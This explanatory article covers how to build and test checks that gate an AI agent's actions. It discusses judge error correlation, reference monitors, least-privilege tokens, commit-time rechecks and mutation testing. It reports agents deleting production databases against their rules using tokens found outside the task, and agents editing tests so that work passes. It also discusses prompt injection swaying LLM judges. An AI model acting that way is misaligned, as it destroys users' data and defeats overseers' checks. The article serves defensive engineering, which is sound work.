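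A judge with a different design may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. They took 84 of the most confident errors made by one such model, Jev, and checked how three ordinary LLM judges had ruled on the same items. Of the 252 rulings, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been unrelated. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. That second model's makers had used an OpenAI model to label some of its training data, so the two kinds of judge had learned partly from related sources.

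### Is the overlap lower among strong judges?

The most encouraging result comes from Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They compared models' judgments of whether an agent's work met a particular requirement with human labels on 2,458 cases. The errors of three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by an average of only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding work. Peng and colleagues conclude that such judges are not interchangeable.

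An overlap of 16.1% can't be set directly against a correlation of 0.39. Overlap usually means the errors two judges share, divided by all the errors that either makes. That figure depends heavily on how often the judges err, because accurate judges have few errors and would rarely share one by chance. On that definition, the studies compare roughly as follows:

| Study and task | Error rate per judge | Overlap if errors were unrelated | Overlap found | φ |
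|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 32% | 19% | 42% | 0.39 |
| Song, planted errors missed | 57% and 63% | 43% | 57% | 0.31 |
| Peng and colleagues, research reports | about 7% | 4% | 16.1% | about 0.2 |
| Peng and colleagues, coding | about 13% | 7% | 20.6% | about 0.2 |

Neither Song nor Peng and colleagues report φ, so the values here are calculated from their counts and accuracies, and those for Peng and colleagues are approximate. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 20% for Kohli's judges, but only a third of that for the coding judges. The strong judges seem less correlated than Kohli's older panel, though still far from independent. In the invented ledger example, a φ of 0.2 would let about 5 wrong corrections a day pass both checks, instead of 1.

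Even 0.2 may be too optimistic for a check on live data, because these measures count false acceptances and false rejections together. Peng and colleagues found that in coding work GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while the other two tended to be too lenient. A strict judge's errors are mostly rejections of good work and a lenient judge's are mostly acceptances of bad work, so the two share few errors. That low overlap is weak evidence of whether they would accept the same bad correction. For the ledger, the relevant φ is the one measured on wrong corrections only.

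The kind of shared error may also matter more than the total. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, compared 18 models from six families using a measure that gave extra weight to questions two models both failed but most others answered correctly. When a model judged another with which it often shared such failures, its approvals tended to be less reliable than usual. The measure had a rank correlation of 0.508 with this loss of reliability, while ordinary correlation between the models' answers predicted almost none of it (0.063). The result is suggestive, but approvals also become less reliable when the model being judged is wrong more often, which could explain part of the association. Using the measure to reweight three judges raised their accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2%, but weighting them by accuracy alone gave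 88.1%.

The company can estimate φ for a particular ledger by running both checks on a set of corrections that accountants know to be wrong. With 100 such corrections and a 5% false acceptance rate for each check, unrelated errors would lead both checks to accept two or more of the same corrections in only about one in 40 samples. If two or three turn up, the checks are probably correlated. Across Kohli's pairs of models, φ ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, which would mean 4 to 12 wrong corrections a day in the ledger example, so it is worth trying several pairs. Calling one judge repeatedly mostly just averages out its randomness.

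### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that mostly safety specialists used the method because each extra version cost as much as the first, and that people are trying it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

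The method assumes that programs written independently will fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had tested much more heavily.

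Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level, in a passage quoted by Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*. They limited this conclusion to the problem they had set. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

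The students didn't copy one another, but they may have failed together because they found the same parts of the problem hard. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, studies this explanation mathematically. Suppose that in the invented ledger example 40 of the 400 wrong corrections involve late payments, and that any competent check has a one in two chance of accepting each of those and never accepts the other 360. Each check then accepts about 20 of the 400, or 5%. If two checks' errors were independent, both would accept the same wrong correction about once in the 400. Because both have trouble with the same 40, they do so about 10 times, which makes φ 0.47 even if the people who built them shared nothing.

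Hiring a second author therefore helps with slips that another person wouldn't make, such as forgetting about instalments. It helps much less with cases that are hard for everyone, where the checks need new evidence, such as the processor's later files. Rewriting the specification doesn't make the check independent either. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used specifications written by the same person in three specification languages, and call its independence "syntactic only". The same would be true if one accountant wrote the agent's instructions in English and the check's rules in SQL, a database query language.

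### A check simple enough to be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) offer a way to combine two checks without assuming that their errors are unrelated. They consider safety systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is ordinary software that presumably contains faults. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it operates.

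In the ledger example, channel A could be an LLM judge that accepts 5% of wrong corrections, and channel B a short deterministic rule. The safe state is to leave the ledger unchanged. If the rule is perfect, it stops every wrong correction it is meant to stop. If it isn't, the worst that can happen is that it accepts everything the judge accepts. The chance that a wrong correction passes both is therefore at most

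(chance that the judge accepts it) × (probability that the rule is not perfect)

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, states the same bound. The two numbers can be multiplied because whether a rule contains a fault doesn't depend on which correction comes next. Two fallible checks may both fail more often on late payments, but a hard correction doesn't make the rule faulty. The bound doesn't include φ because it already assumes the worst case for an imperfect rule.

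If the company's engineers are 90% sure that the rule is perfect, the bound is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. On average, at most 2 wrong corrections a day will pass, compared with about 8 for a second fallible check at φ = 0.39. That average combines a 90% probability that none will pass with a 10% probability that up to 20 will pass every day until somebody finds the fault.

A check can be perfect only with respect to a particular claim. In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby judges perfection against the critical claims in the system's safety argument, because a written specification may itself be wrong. For the ledger, an engineer could perhaps write a perfect rule for "every reversal matches exactly one payment, for the same customer and amount, that nobody has reversed before", but nobody can write one for "the customer paid only once". Suppose 300 of the 400 wrong corrections violate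 the first rule, the other 100 involve late payments, and the judge accepts 5% of each group. Adding the rule reduces the expected number of wrong corrections accepted from the first group from 15 to at most 1.5, but the expected 5 from the second group still pass.

The argument applies to a small deterministic check only under certain conditions:

- Someone can examine all of the code and every case it can meet. A long record of passed tests won't do, because at very high reliability failures are too rare to count. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, make this point about aircraft software, and add that experiments can't establish independence between versions at that level either.
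- The rule can stop a correction alone. If it is one vote among three, two fallible judges can outvote it.
- The data it reads are right at the moment of the commit. A flawless comparison with a stale ledger gives a wrong answer.
- Rejecting is safe. Leaving a duplicate in the ledger overnight usually is, but blocking an urgent repair to a failing server may not be. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to channels that act when they shouldn't.
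- Nobody, including the agent, has changed the code since the analysis, which also depends on who has permission to change it.

The engineers' own beliefs can still introduce dependence. If they judged both the rule and the LLM judge against the same misreading of the accounting manual, they will be too confident in both, and multiplying the two numbers will exaggerate the protection. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, estimating three quantities is still enough to set a cautious bound. For a ledger, it may be more useful to have the rule's claim reviewed by someone who had no part in configuring the judge.

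Even a perfect rule protects only against the errors it checks for, so a fallible check has to handle the rest, such as the network defects that EvidenceNet's rules didn't cover.

### How much of the agent's reasoning to show

An LLM judge that reads the agent's explanation may adopt its conclusion, an effect known as anchoring. In a pilot that Song describes, which was not peer reviewed, models that reviewed work in sequence and could see the earlier conclusions only confirmed them. In Song's main experiment, however, reviewing in a new session brought only a small gain. Claude scored 28.6 in a new session and 27.1 in the session where it had done the work, a difference that was not statistically significant. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reports that were correct.

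Withholding too much information from a reviewer can make its reviews worse. Song also compared reviewers given the original request with reviewers given only the finished work. GPT-5.4's average score barely changed without the request, but its score fell from 37.2 to 29.8 on code and rose from 15.4 to 25.8 on presentation scripts. Song gives no margins of error for these figures, so they are only a hint. The drop on code would make sense, since a reviewer that isn't told what a function is for can't detect that it does the wrong thing.

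Reviewers from other developers also raised at least 136 false alarms by claiming that tools or features in Claude's work didn't exist. Withholding the request from reviewers slightly reduced false alarms caused by such gaps in knowledge. A ledger judge could similarly reject a payment method introduced after its training, and giving it the relevant line from the company's current list of methods would prevent this.

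A company can separate the arguments in an agent's explanation, such as "this is clearly a duplicate", from the pointers to evidence, such as the number of the email in which the customer says the second payment was for her sister's order. The check needs the pointers but not the arguments. The agent can submit record numbers, and the check can fetch those records itself, along with others the agent didn't mention. The check should always receive the full acceptance condition, because that comes from the company, not the agent.

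Jin and colleagues went further and used the disagreement itself as a test. When the model answered again without seeing its original answer and reached a different one, it had to name the smallest visible difference that would decide between the two. A new session then looked for that detail in the image without knowing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the observation into a verdict. This caught only 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had previously accepted, and it overturned 12.1% of the right ones. At that rate, it would overturn about 1,140 of the 9,408 right corrections that pass the ledger's check each day.

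The same idea can be applied more precisely to ledger data. The $120 payments could be explained by double booking or late reporting. A second payment should appear in the processor's later files only if the cause was late reporting, and a database query can check for it without using either explanation as input.

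## Making sure every action passes the check before it takes effect

Even a perfect check can block only the bad corrections that are submitted to it. If the agent, or a script it starts, can write to the ledger another way, the ledger may contain errors that the check's error rates don't account for.

### The reference monitor

In computer security, a "reference monitor" is a component that checks every access to protected data. The idea goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements: the system invokes it for every access, nobody under its control can tamper with it, and it is small enough for someone to verify. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies these requirements to AI agents and adds that the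 monitor must be outside the model.

Anderson's panel didn't trust testing to show that a system had no way around its controls. "Tiger teams" were already testing computers by trying to break into them, and every attempt the panel knew of had succeeded. The panel wrote that a failed attempt would only have left the system's security unknown. A company therefore needs a list of every route to its data, and such lists are easy to get wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an experimental operating system for agents, at first claimed that its gate covered all 123 routes from agents to the system. A rebuilt test found 59 routes and showed that the gate covered 43 of them, and the developer withdrew the claim.

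Many checks examine the tool calls an agent announces. *Kairos* (2026) points out that these checks cover only the actions the agent declares. Its own monitor works at a lower level, examining all data that enter or leave the agent's isolated environment. For a company with a ledger, the database is usually the easiest place to make sure every action is checked, because every change to the ledger goes through it.

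The three requirements might look like this in the ledger example. The "commit program" is a short program that takes the agent's draft, obtains the verdicts and posts the correction.

| Requirement (invented ledger example) | Permissions | Credentials | Code ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | The agent can read the ledger and write drafts to a separate table, but can't write to the ledger | Only the commit program has a password for posting agent corrections, and no machine the agent uses stores it | One engineer keeps the list of all programs and people who can write to the ledger |
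| Tamper-proof | The agent can't change the check's code, settings, test data or logs | The check runs under its own account | An accountant and an engineer must both approve any change to the check |
| Small enough to verify | The commit program can post reversals of up to $500 and nothing else | Each credential serves one task, so people can easily list what it allows | Someone other than the programmer reads the whole commit program |

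An LLM judge can't meet the third requirement because nobody can verify it by reading it. The commit program only has to refuse any correction that lacks the required verdicts, so it is simple enough to verify that way. Keeping the two separate lets the company use a large, fallible judge without making the commit program complex or unreliable.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

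The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before they reach customers. It ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found the token it needed, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control Railway's services, and deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and that the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were.

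Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. It also allowed everything else the account could do, including deleting volumes.

Cursor's written instructions to the agent and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited destructive actions. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. This list, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation after the fact whether or not it is true. At most, the list shows that the model could read the rules. The one rule the agent quoted at length was about commands in git, a version-control program, and didn't mention storage.

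A more complete rule might have made the deletion less likely, but it couldn't have prevented it. Instructions are part of the text a model uses to produce its next action. If the model produces a forbidden command anyway, the instructions can't stop it from running. *Ring-0 by Default* adds that a rule in the prompt reaches the model together with the untrusted data it is meant to control, so the data can override it. A similar case occurred before the PocketOS deletion. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes, despite instructions to wait for human approval.

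Railway's API didn't ask for confirmation and offered no way to undo the deletion. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, confirms that the API deleted volumes immediately, while the dashboard, the web page where people manage their services, gave them 48 hours to undo a deletion. In the terms of 1972, the safeguard existed but the system didn't always invoke it.

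The two accounts disagree about the tokens. Crane says that every Railway token could do everything and that users had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's documentation, *Public API*, partly supports both. Customers can limit a token to one workspace or one environment, such as staging, but none of the three standard token types limits which operations a token allows. A token restricted to staging should therefore have kept the agent out of production, but one created to manage production domains could presumably still have deleted production volumes. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a thread on Railway's forum, dimau asked for a read-only token. Another user replied that there were none and suggested instructing the agent to ask permission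 first, which is the same kind of safeguard PocketOS had relied on.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, says Railway kept them in the same volume, so the command deleted them too. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway did recover the data, according to an April 27 post by the founder that Tom's Hardware reproduces in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). At that point, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

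Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, announced that deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting backups too and will reconsider how it presents the choice of tokens. The wait limits the damage from a wrong deletion, but it doesn't check the command, and the volume is still lost if nobody notices the mistake within 48 hours.

### Giving the agent fewer permissions than its user

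An agent that logs in as an employee can normally do whatever that employee can do. After the PocketOS deletion, a security specialist quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* recommended giving each agent its own account with only the permissions it needs.

Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) announced on September 3 that administrators can limit what an agent may do on a user's behalf. The agent gets only the permissions that both the user's roles and this limit allow. According to Snowflake's documentation, *Restricted Session Scope for agents*, the database applies the limit to every request, and nobody can loosen it from within the agent's session. An administrator could, for instance, let agents read production data but write only to a test database.

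The documentation is also frank about the gaps, and anyone listing the routes to a ledger would have to go through them:

- A stored procedure, a small program kept in the database, may run with its owner's permissions instead of the agent's. It can then change tables that the agent may only read.
- If an administrator blocks a powerful role, the agent keeps any of that role's permissions that its current role inherits.
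- A policy for a single user replaces the company-wide policy instead of adding to it.
- A ceiling set through such a policy applies only when Snowflake registers that an agent is active. An application can instead attach the ceiling to the agent's token, and it then applies to every session that uses the token.

One of Snowflake's sample policies makes production read-only for agents but lets them run stored procedures in any database. If one of those procedures runs with its owner's permissions and changes production tables, an agent could presumably change those tables by calling the procedure.

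The same feature is also a good way to build the gate. In the ledger example, the agent would have no permission to write to the ledger itself but could call one stored procedure that writes to it, and that procedure would get the verdicts before posting anything. This is safe only if someone has read the procedure and knows which others the agent can call.

### Protecting the check from the agent and the data

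Mitra's loop, mentioned earlier, could have deleted the failing test without any intention to deceive. An agent in a loop has to produce work that passes the check, and weakening the check achieves this as well as doing the work. If a model's training rewarded passing tests, it may also have rewarded changes to the tests. Editing a test is often legitimate, because programmers have to update tests when they deliberately change what a program does. An agent with permission to edit both the work and the test has to judge whether its edit to the test is legitimate, and nobody else checks that judgment.

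The agent therefore shouldn't be able to change anything that affects the verdict. For the invented ledger check, that includes the code, the list of permitted reasons, the $500 limit and the accountants' verified sample. The commit program should load the check from a protected copy, not from the agent's working folder. The agent may be right that a rule is wrong, so it can propose a change to the rule's owner, but the old rule still applies to corrections already waiting.

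Data can interfere with an LLM judge even if nobody touches its code. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is judging as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell the sentences it should follow from those it should only assess. Payment references and customer emails come from outside the company, and a sentence in one of them may sway the verdict, whether or not the writer meant it to. *Ring-0 by Default* notes that moving the judge out of the agent's prompt doesn't solve this, because the judge still reads text that the agent controls.

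This is another reason to let the fixed rules stop a correction regardless of the judge's verdict. It also helps to ask the judge a narrow question, such as whether the customer mentions a second order, and to accept only "yes", "no" or "unclear". The judge needs no tools or passwords, so if some text does sway it, it gives one wrong verdict but can't take a wrong action itself.

The agent also reads outside text, which someone could use to steer it (prompt injection). *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps a list of the tools the agent may use and withdraws some of them once the agent has read an untrusted source. Under a strict version of this rule, the ledger agent could hardly ever submit a correction, because almost every payment carries a reference that a customer typed. The company could instead split the work between two sessions. The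 first would read the emails and return only a record number and a reason from the closed list. The second would draft the correction without ever seeing the emails.

### When the data change after the verdict

A correct verdict can be out of date by the time the change is committed, as it was when the clerk removed the duplicate at 9:02. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes the same problem in an October 2025 outage that involved ordinary automation and no AI agent.

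DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, programs look up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of network addresses. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for these directory entries. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently of each other, so that the system keeps working if one copy fails. On the night of October 19, two of the Enactors got in each other's way:

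1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It was, but unusual delays then held up its work.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor began to delete plans much older than the one it had just applied.
4. The first Enactor, which hadn't repeated its check, wrote its old plan over the new one for DynamoDB's main address in the region.
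5. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and with it every network address for DynamoDB in the region.

After that, no Enactor could apply a new plan, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand. DynamoDB's errors lasted almost three hours, and the effects on other services lasted until the following afternoon.

The Enactors already made each change in a transaction, which a database carries out either completely or not at all. This didn't help because they compared the two plans' ages once, at the start, outside the transaction.

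The ledger faces the same risk on a smaller scale. Suppose, again hypothetically, that each customer's account changes at random times, once a day on average. The chance that it changes within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*). In the four minutes between the agent's reading at 9:00 and the commit at 9:04, that chance is about 0.28%, or 26 of the 9,428 corrections the check accepts each day. If the check waits two days for the processor's later files, the chance rises to 86%. Most of these changes will be harmless, such as a new purchase, but the software can't confirm that without reading the account again.

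The most direct remedy is to repeat the check at commit time. The commit program locks the relevant entries so that nobody else can change them, runs the fixed rules again, and posts the correction in the same transaction. An LLM judge is too slow for this, so it should give its verdict beforehand and run again only if something it read has changed. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar cycle, in which a monitor pauses each tool call, works out the state it would produce, and commits or discards the result. In that formal model, only the agent's calls change the data, but clerks and billing runs also change a ledger.

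The database can show whether an account has changed by adding one to its version number at every change. If the check read version 17, the commit program instructs the database to post the correction only if the account is still at version 17. Version numbers on individual payments wouldn't be enough. If the clerk cancels the duplicate at 9:02 by adding a reversing entry, the two original payments stay as they were, and so do their version numbers. The account's version number would change, but any unrelated purchase made after the check would also change it and block the correction. A simpler and better rule for this error is that the database accepts only one reversal per payment.

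A verdict should also apply only to the exact action that the check examined. The commit program can compute a fingerprint of the draft and store it with the verdict and an expiry time. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the amount, the customer or any other detail. The program then posts only a correction with the same fingerprint. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) describes a related system that checks the agent's description of an action against the application's own records. It requires a new decision at the moment of action, even if a reviewer has already approved the action. Its developers have tested it mainly on cases they wrote themselves, not in production.

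Each approval should work only once. Suppose the commit program posts the $120 correction but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the loop sends the correction again, it may deduct another $120 from the ledger. Railway warns in its documentation that retrying a command that changes something may carry it out twice. A database that records each approval's number can reject the second attempt.

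*Kairos* adds that if the monitor refuses an action that is waiting for approval, it must notify the agent. Otherwise, the agent continues as if the action had taken effect. In the ledger example, the agent might base its next correction on a balance that doesn't exist.

### When the check times out or crashes

Someone has to decide in advance what happens to an action if the check returns no result. The software can block the action ("fail closed") or let it through ("fail open").

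For the ledger, the case for blocking is strong. If the agent's 10,000 proposals arrive evenly through the day, an hour without the check would let through about 417 corrections, 17 of them wrong. That is nearly as many as the check lets through in a whole normal day. More generally, write *p* for the share of proposals that are wrong, *L* for the loss from a wrong action and *D* for the cost of delaying a right one. Blocking is better if

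*L* / *D* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

If 4% of proposals are wrong, the right side is 24. Delaying a correction by an hour does almost no harm, so even a modest loss from a wrong entry justifies blocking. The threshold of 24 may also be too high, because checks probably time out more often on long and unusual cases, and more of those may be wrong.

The case for letting actions through depends on *D* being large. If an agent wants to restart a failed payment server, each minute of waiting may do more harm than a mistaken restart. A faulty check can also do harm by blocking. During the AWS outage, health checks wrongly marked working network equipment as faulty because they tested new servers before the network settings had reached them. The automation kept taking the equipment out of service until engineers switched off part of the automation and brought the working equipment back. AWS is now limiting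 how much capacity the automation can remove.

Letting actions through when the check fails also requires the software to detect the failure. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass a system that supplies account information if that system didn't respond successfully. During the outage, the system responded, but with invalid information, so the bypass never started and legitimate customers couldn't open support cases. A gate that blocks by default can avoid this problem by allowing an action only when it receives a complete, valid approval for that exact action.

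Most ledger corrections can wait. The software should hold the draft and try the check again. If it returned the draft as rejected, the agent might change a correction that was right. But a large backlog can itself cause failures. After DynamoDB recovered, the system that manages AWS's servers had so much work waiting that tasks timed out before it could finish them and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit new work and restart parts of the system. If the invented ledger check were down for six hours, about 2,500 corrections would be waiting, many of them based on old data. The commit program should release them gradually and check each one against the current ledger.

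A named employee can have a separate credential for the few corrections that can't wait, stored where the agent can't reach it. Every use of that credential should leave a record. The company should also test the gate by switching off the check on a copy of the ledger and confirming that the agent can no longer post anything. The tests in *Governed MCP* include this case.

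## Finding out which failures the check can catch

Once every correction has to pass the check, the wrong entries in the ledger are the ones it accepted. The hypothetical ledger check has a false acceptance rate of 5% and accepts 20 wrong corrections a day, but the rate doesn't show whether those 20 contain the same kind of error or several kinds.

### Two checks with the same error rate

Suppose the 400 wrong corrections fall into five classes. Check A misses one in 20 of the corrections in each class. Check B catches every correction in four of the classes but has no rule about exchange rates, so it accepts every correction that converts a foreign payment at an out-of-date rate.

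| Class of wrong correction (invented ledger example) | Per day | Check A accepts | Check B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses a payment that someone has already reversed | 140 | 7 | 0 |
| Reverses another customer's payment | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Has the wrong amount | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| Removes a real payment that the processor reported late | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses a stale exchange rate | 20 | 1 | 20 |
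| All classes | 400 | 20 | 20 |

The false acceptance rate alone doesn't distinguish A from B, but they need different remedies. A's misses are scattered, so a better judge, or a second check with different weaknesses, would reduce all five. B needs one rule that compares the date of the exchange rate with the date of the payment. A second judge that also accepts the stored rate without checking it would let the same 20 through.

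B is also more fragile. If the company starts selling abroad and the number of stale rates rises from 20 to 200 a day, A will accept 29 wrong corrections a day and B will accept 200. B's false acceptance rate will rise from 5% to 34% even though nobody changed the check.

A real check can reliably catch some types of fault and miss others entirely. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted six types of fault in correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk, 50 of each. A checker with eight fixed rules caught four types every time and the other two never, so its average of 67% doesn't describe how well it did on any one type. None of the rules covered the two types it missed. In one, the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. In the other, it added an invented promise to its reply to the customer.

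### Listing the failure classes

Nobody can measure a catch rate for a class of failure that isn't on the list. There are three places to look for classes, and each tends to supply some that the others lack.

A list of failures can start with past incidents. For the ledger, these include every correction that accountants later reversed and every customer complaint about a wrong reminder. Someone can find more by going through the acceptance condition and asking how a correction could violate each line. For example, a correction could violate "Reverses exactly one of the two payments" by reversing both, reversing neither, or reversing somebody else's payment.

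The last place to look for possible failures is the structure of the data. An engineer asks how each field and each link between tables could mislead. The value may be missing, out of date, in another unit, or attached to the wrong record. Venkat and Anjali (2026) give an example in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* Someone asks how many sites in one state hold a chemical. A reasonable query on the location column runs without an error and returns 2, but the right answer is 213. The organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now puts the state in the site's identifier.

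Stale exchange rates are a failure class that comes from this last source. The acceptance condition for the $120 duplicate doesn't mention exchange rates, so going through it line by line would never reveal this class, and stale rates may not have caused an incident yet. But every rate in the ledger has a date, and a rate can be from the wrong date.

The list soon becomes too long to test at once, so the company has to rank it. A rough measure of harm is how often a class of error is likely to occur, multiplied by the cost of fixing one. Errors that nobody can undo belong near the top even if they are rare.

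### Planting the faults

The usual way to test a check against such a list comes from mutation testing, which programmers have used since the 1970s to find out how good their tests are. As *Test vs Mutant* (2026) explains, a tool makes small changes to a program to create faulty versions, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make a test fail. For instance, if a program rejects reversals above $500, a mutant might also reject reversals of exactly $500. If all the tests still pass, none of them tries a reversal of exactly $500.

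Many teams instead measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reviews research showing that coverage is a weak guide to how many faults a set of tests finds once the size of the set is taken into account, whereas detecting mutants correlates with detecting real faults. The review also mentions a system at Meta that generates mutants for particular classes of fault, which is close to what a data check needs.

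To apply the method to live data, the company mutates a correction instead of a program and uses the check in place of the tests. An accountant picks a case where the right correction is known, introduces one error into that correction, and submits it to the check on a copy of the ledger.

| Class (invented ledger example) | Where the company finds it | How to plant it |
|---|---|---|
| Already reversed | The incident in which a clerk removed the duplicate at 9:02 | Post the reversal on the copy, then submit it again |
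| Another customer's payment | The acceptance condition | Substitute a payment of the same amount by somebody else |
| Wrong amount | The acceptance condition | Swap two digits |
| Late payment | A complaint about a reminder for money already paid | Take two real payments and move one to a later file from the processor |
| Stale exchange rate | The date attached to each rate | Substitute the rate from a week earlier |

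When a fault is planted, everything that follows from it should be changed to match. If the accountant swaps two digits in the amount but leaves the agent's explanation alone, a judge can catch the fault from a mismatch that a real error wouldn't contain. After Venkat and Anjali altered a database query, they ran the altered version and had the model write a new answer from the wrong rows.

Testers can alter an agent's actions in the same way. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) edits records of what an agent did by deleting a successful tool call, replacing its result with an error, or moving the call after the final reply. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 changes to agents' permissions and the connections between them in ten workflows, then ran different sets of tests to see which changes each set detected.

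The best of three ordinary test sets, a stand-in for a developer's quick tests, detected 72% of the changes that affected how the agents worked together and 56% of the changes that let an agent use a forbidden tool. All three sets detected only 19% to 28% of the deleted restrictions that had any visible effect. An ordinary test gives an agent a permitted task, so it still passes when a restriction has been deleted. A test that attempts the forbidden action would catch the deletion. For the ledger, this means telling the agent to write to the ledger directly and confirming that the database rejects the write.

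Some changes planted as faults turn out to be harmless. Replacing Sunday's exchange rate with Saturday's changes nothing if the market was closed on both days. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) collected 120 pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs, then found that six of the supposedly faulty designs worked properly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all the bugs that reviewing models had apparently missed. Somebody should therefore confirm that each planted fault is real before counting a miss against the check.

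### Recording a catch rate for each class

The company needs to plant enough faults in each class, including the rare ones. A sample of 100 wrong corrections in their natural proportions would contain about five stale exchange rates, too few to measure how reliably the check catches them. Sixty faults in each class are enough to distinguish a class the check nearly always catches from one it often misses, although catching all 60 wouldn't prove that it will catch the next one.

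Testing an equal number of wrong corrections from each class changes the overall average, however. Check B would catch 80% of them, because it misses one of the five classes, but it catches 95% of the wrong corrections that occur in a normal day. Both figures are correct for their own mix of classes, so the company should record a separate rate for each class and weight the rates by natural frequency only when it needs a total.

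The test also has to include the unaltered corrections, because a check that rejects everything will catch every planted fault. One of Mohammadi's judges, a small language model, came close to this, flagging 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. Another judge read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, so it had no way to detect the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with those faults, but it flagged the clean versions just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of clean runs flagged from the share of their faulty versions flagged, which gives this judge a score of zero on those faults.

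Venkat and Anjali studied a system that answers questions about databases and withholds any answer that scores too low. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind, and recorded which answers the system had already been withholding before they added the errors.

| Planted error | Withheld, of 60 | Newly withheld, of those not withheld before |
|---|---|---|
| Query names a table that doesn't exist | 60 | 39 of 39 |
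| Query joins tables on columns that don't match | 60 | 38 of 38 |
| Answer treats a placeholder code, such as −1, as a value | 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Answer contains a number that isn't in the results | 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Wrong time window | 54 | 32 of 35 |
| Answers a different question | 45 | 29 of 40 |
| Wrong calculation, such as a sum instead of an average | 45 | 26 of 37 |
| Leaves out part of the question | 42 | 28 of 40 |

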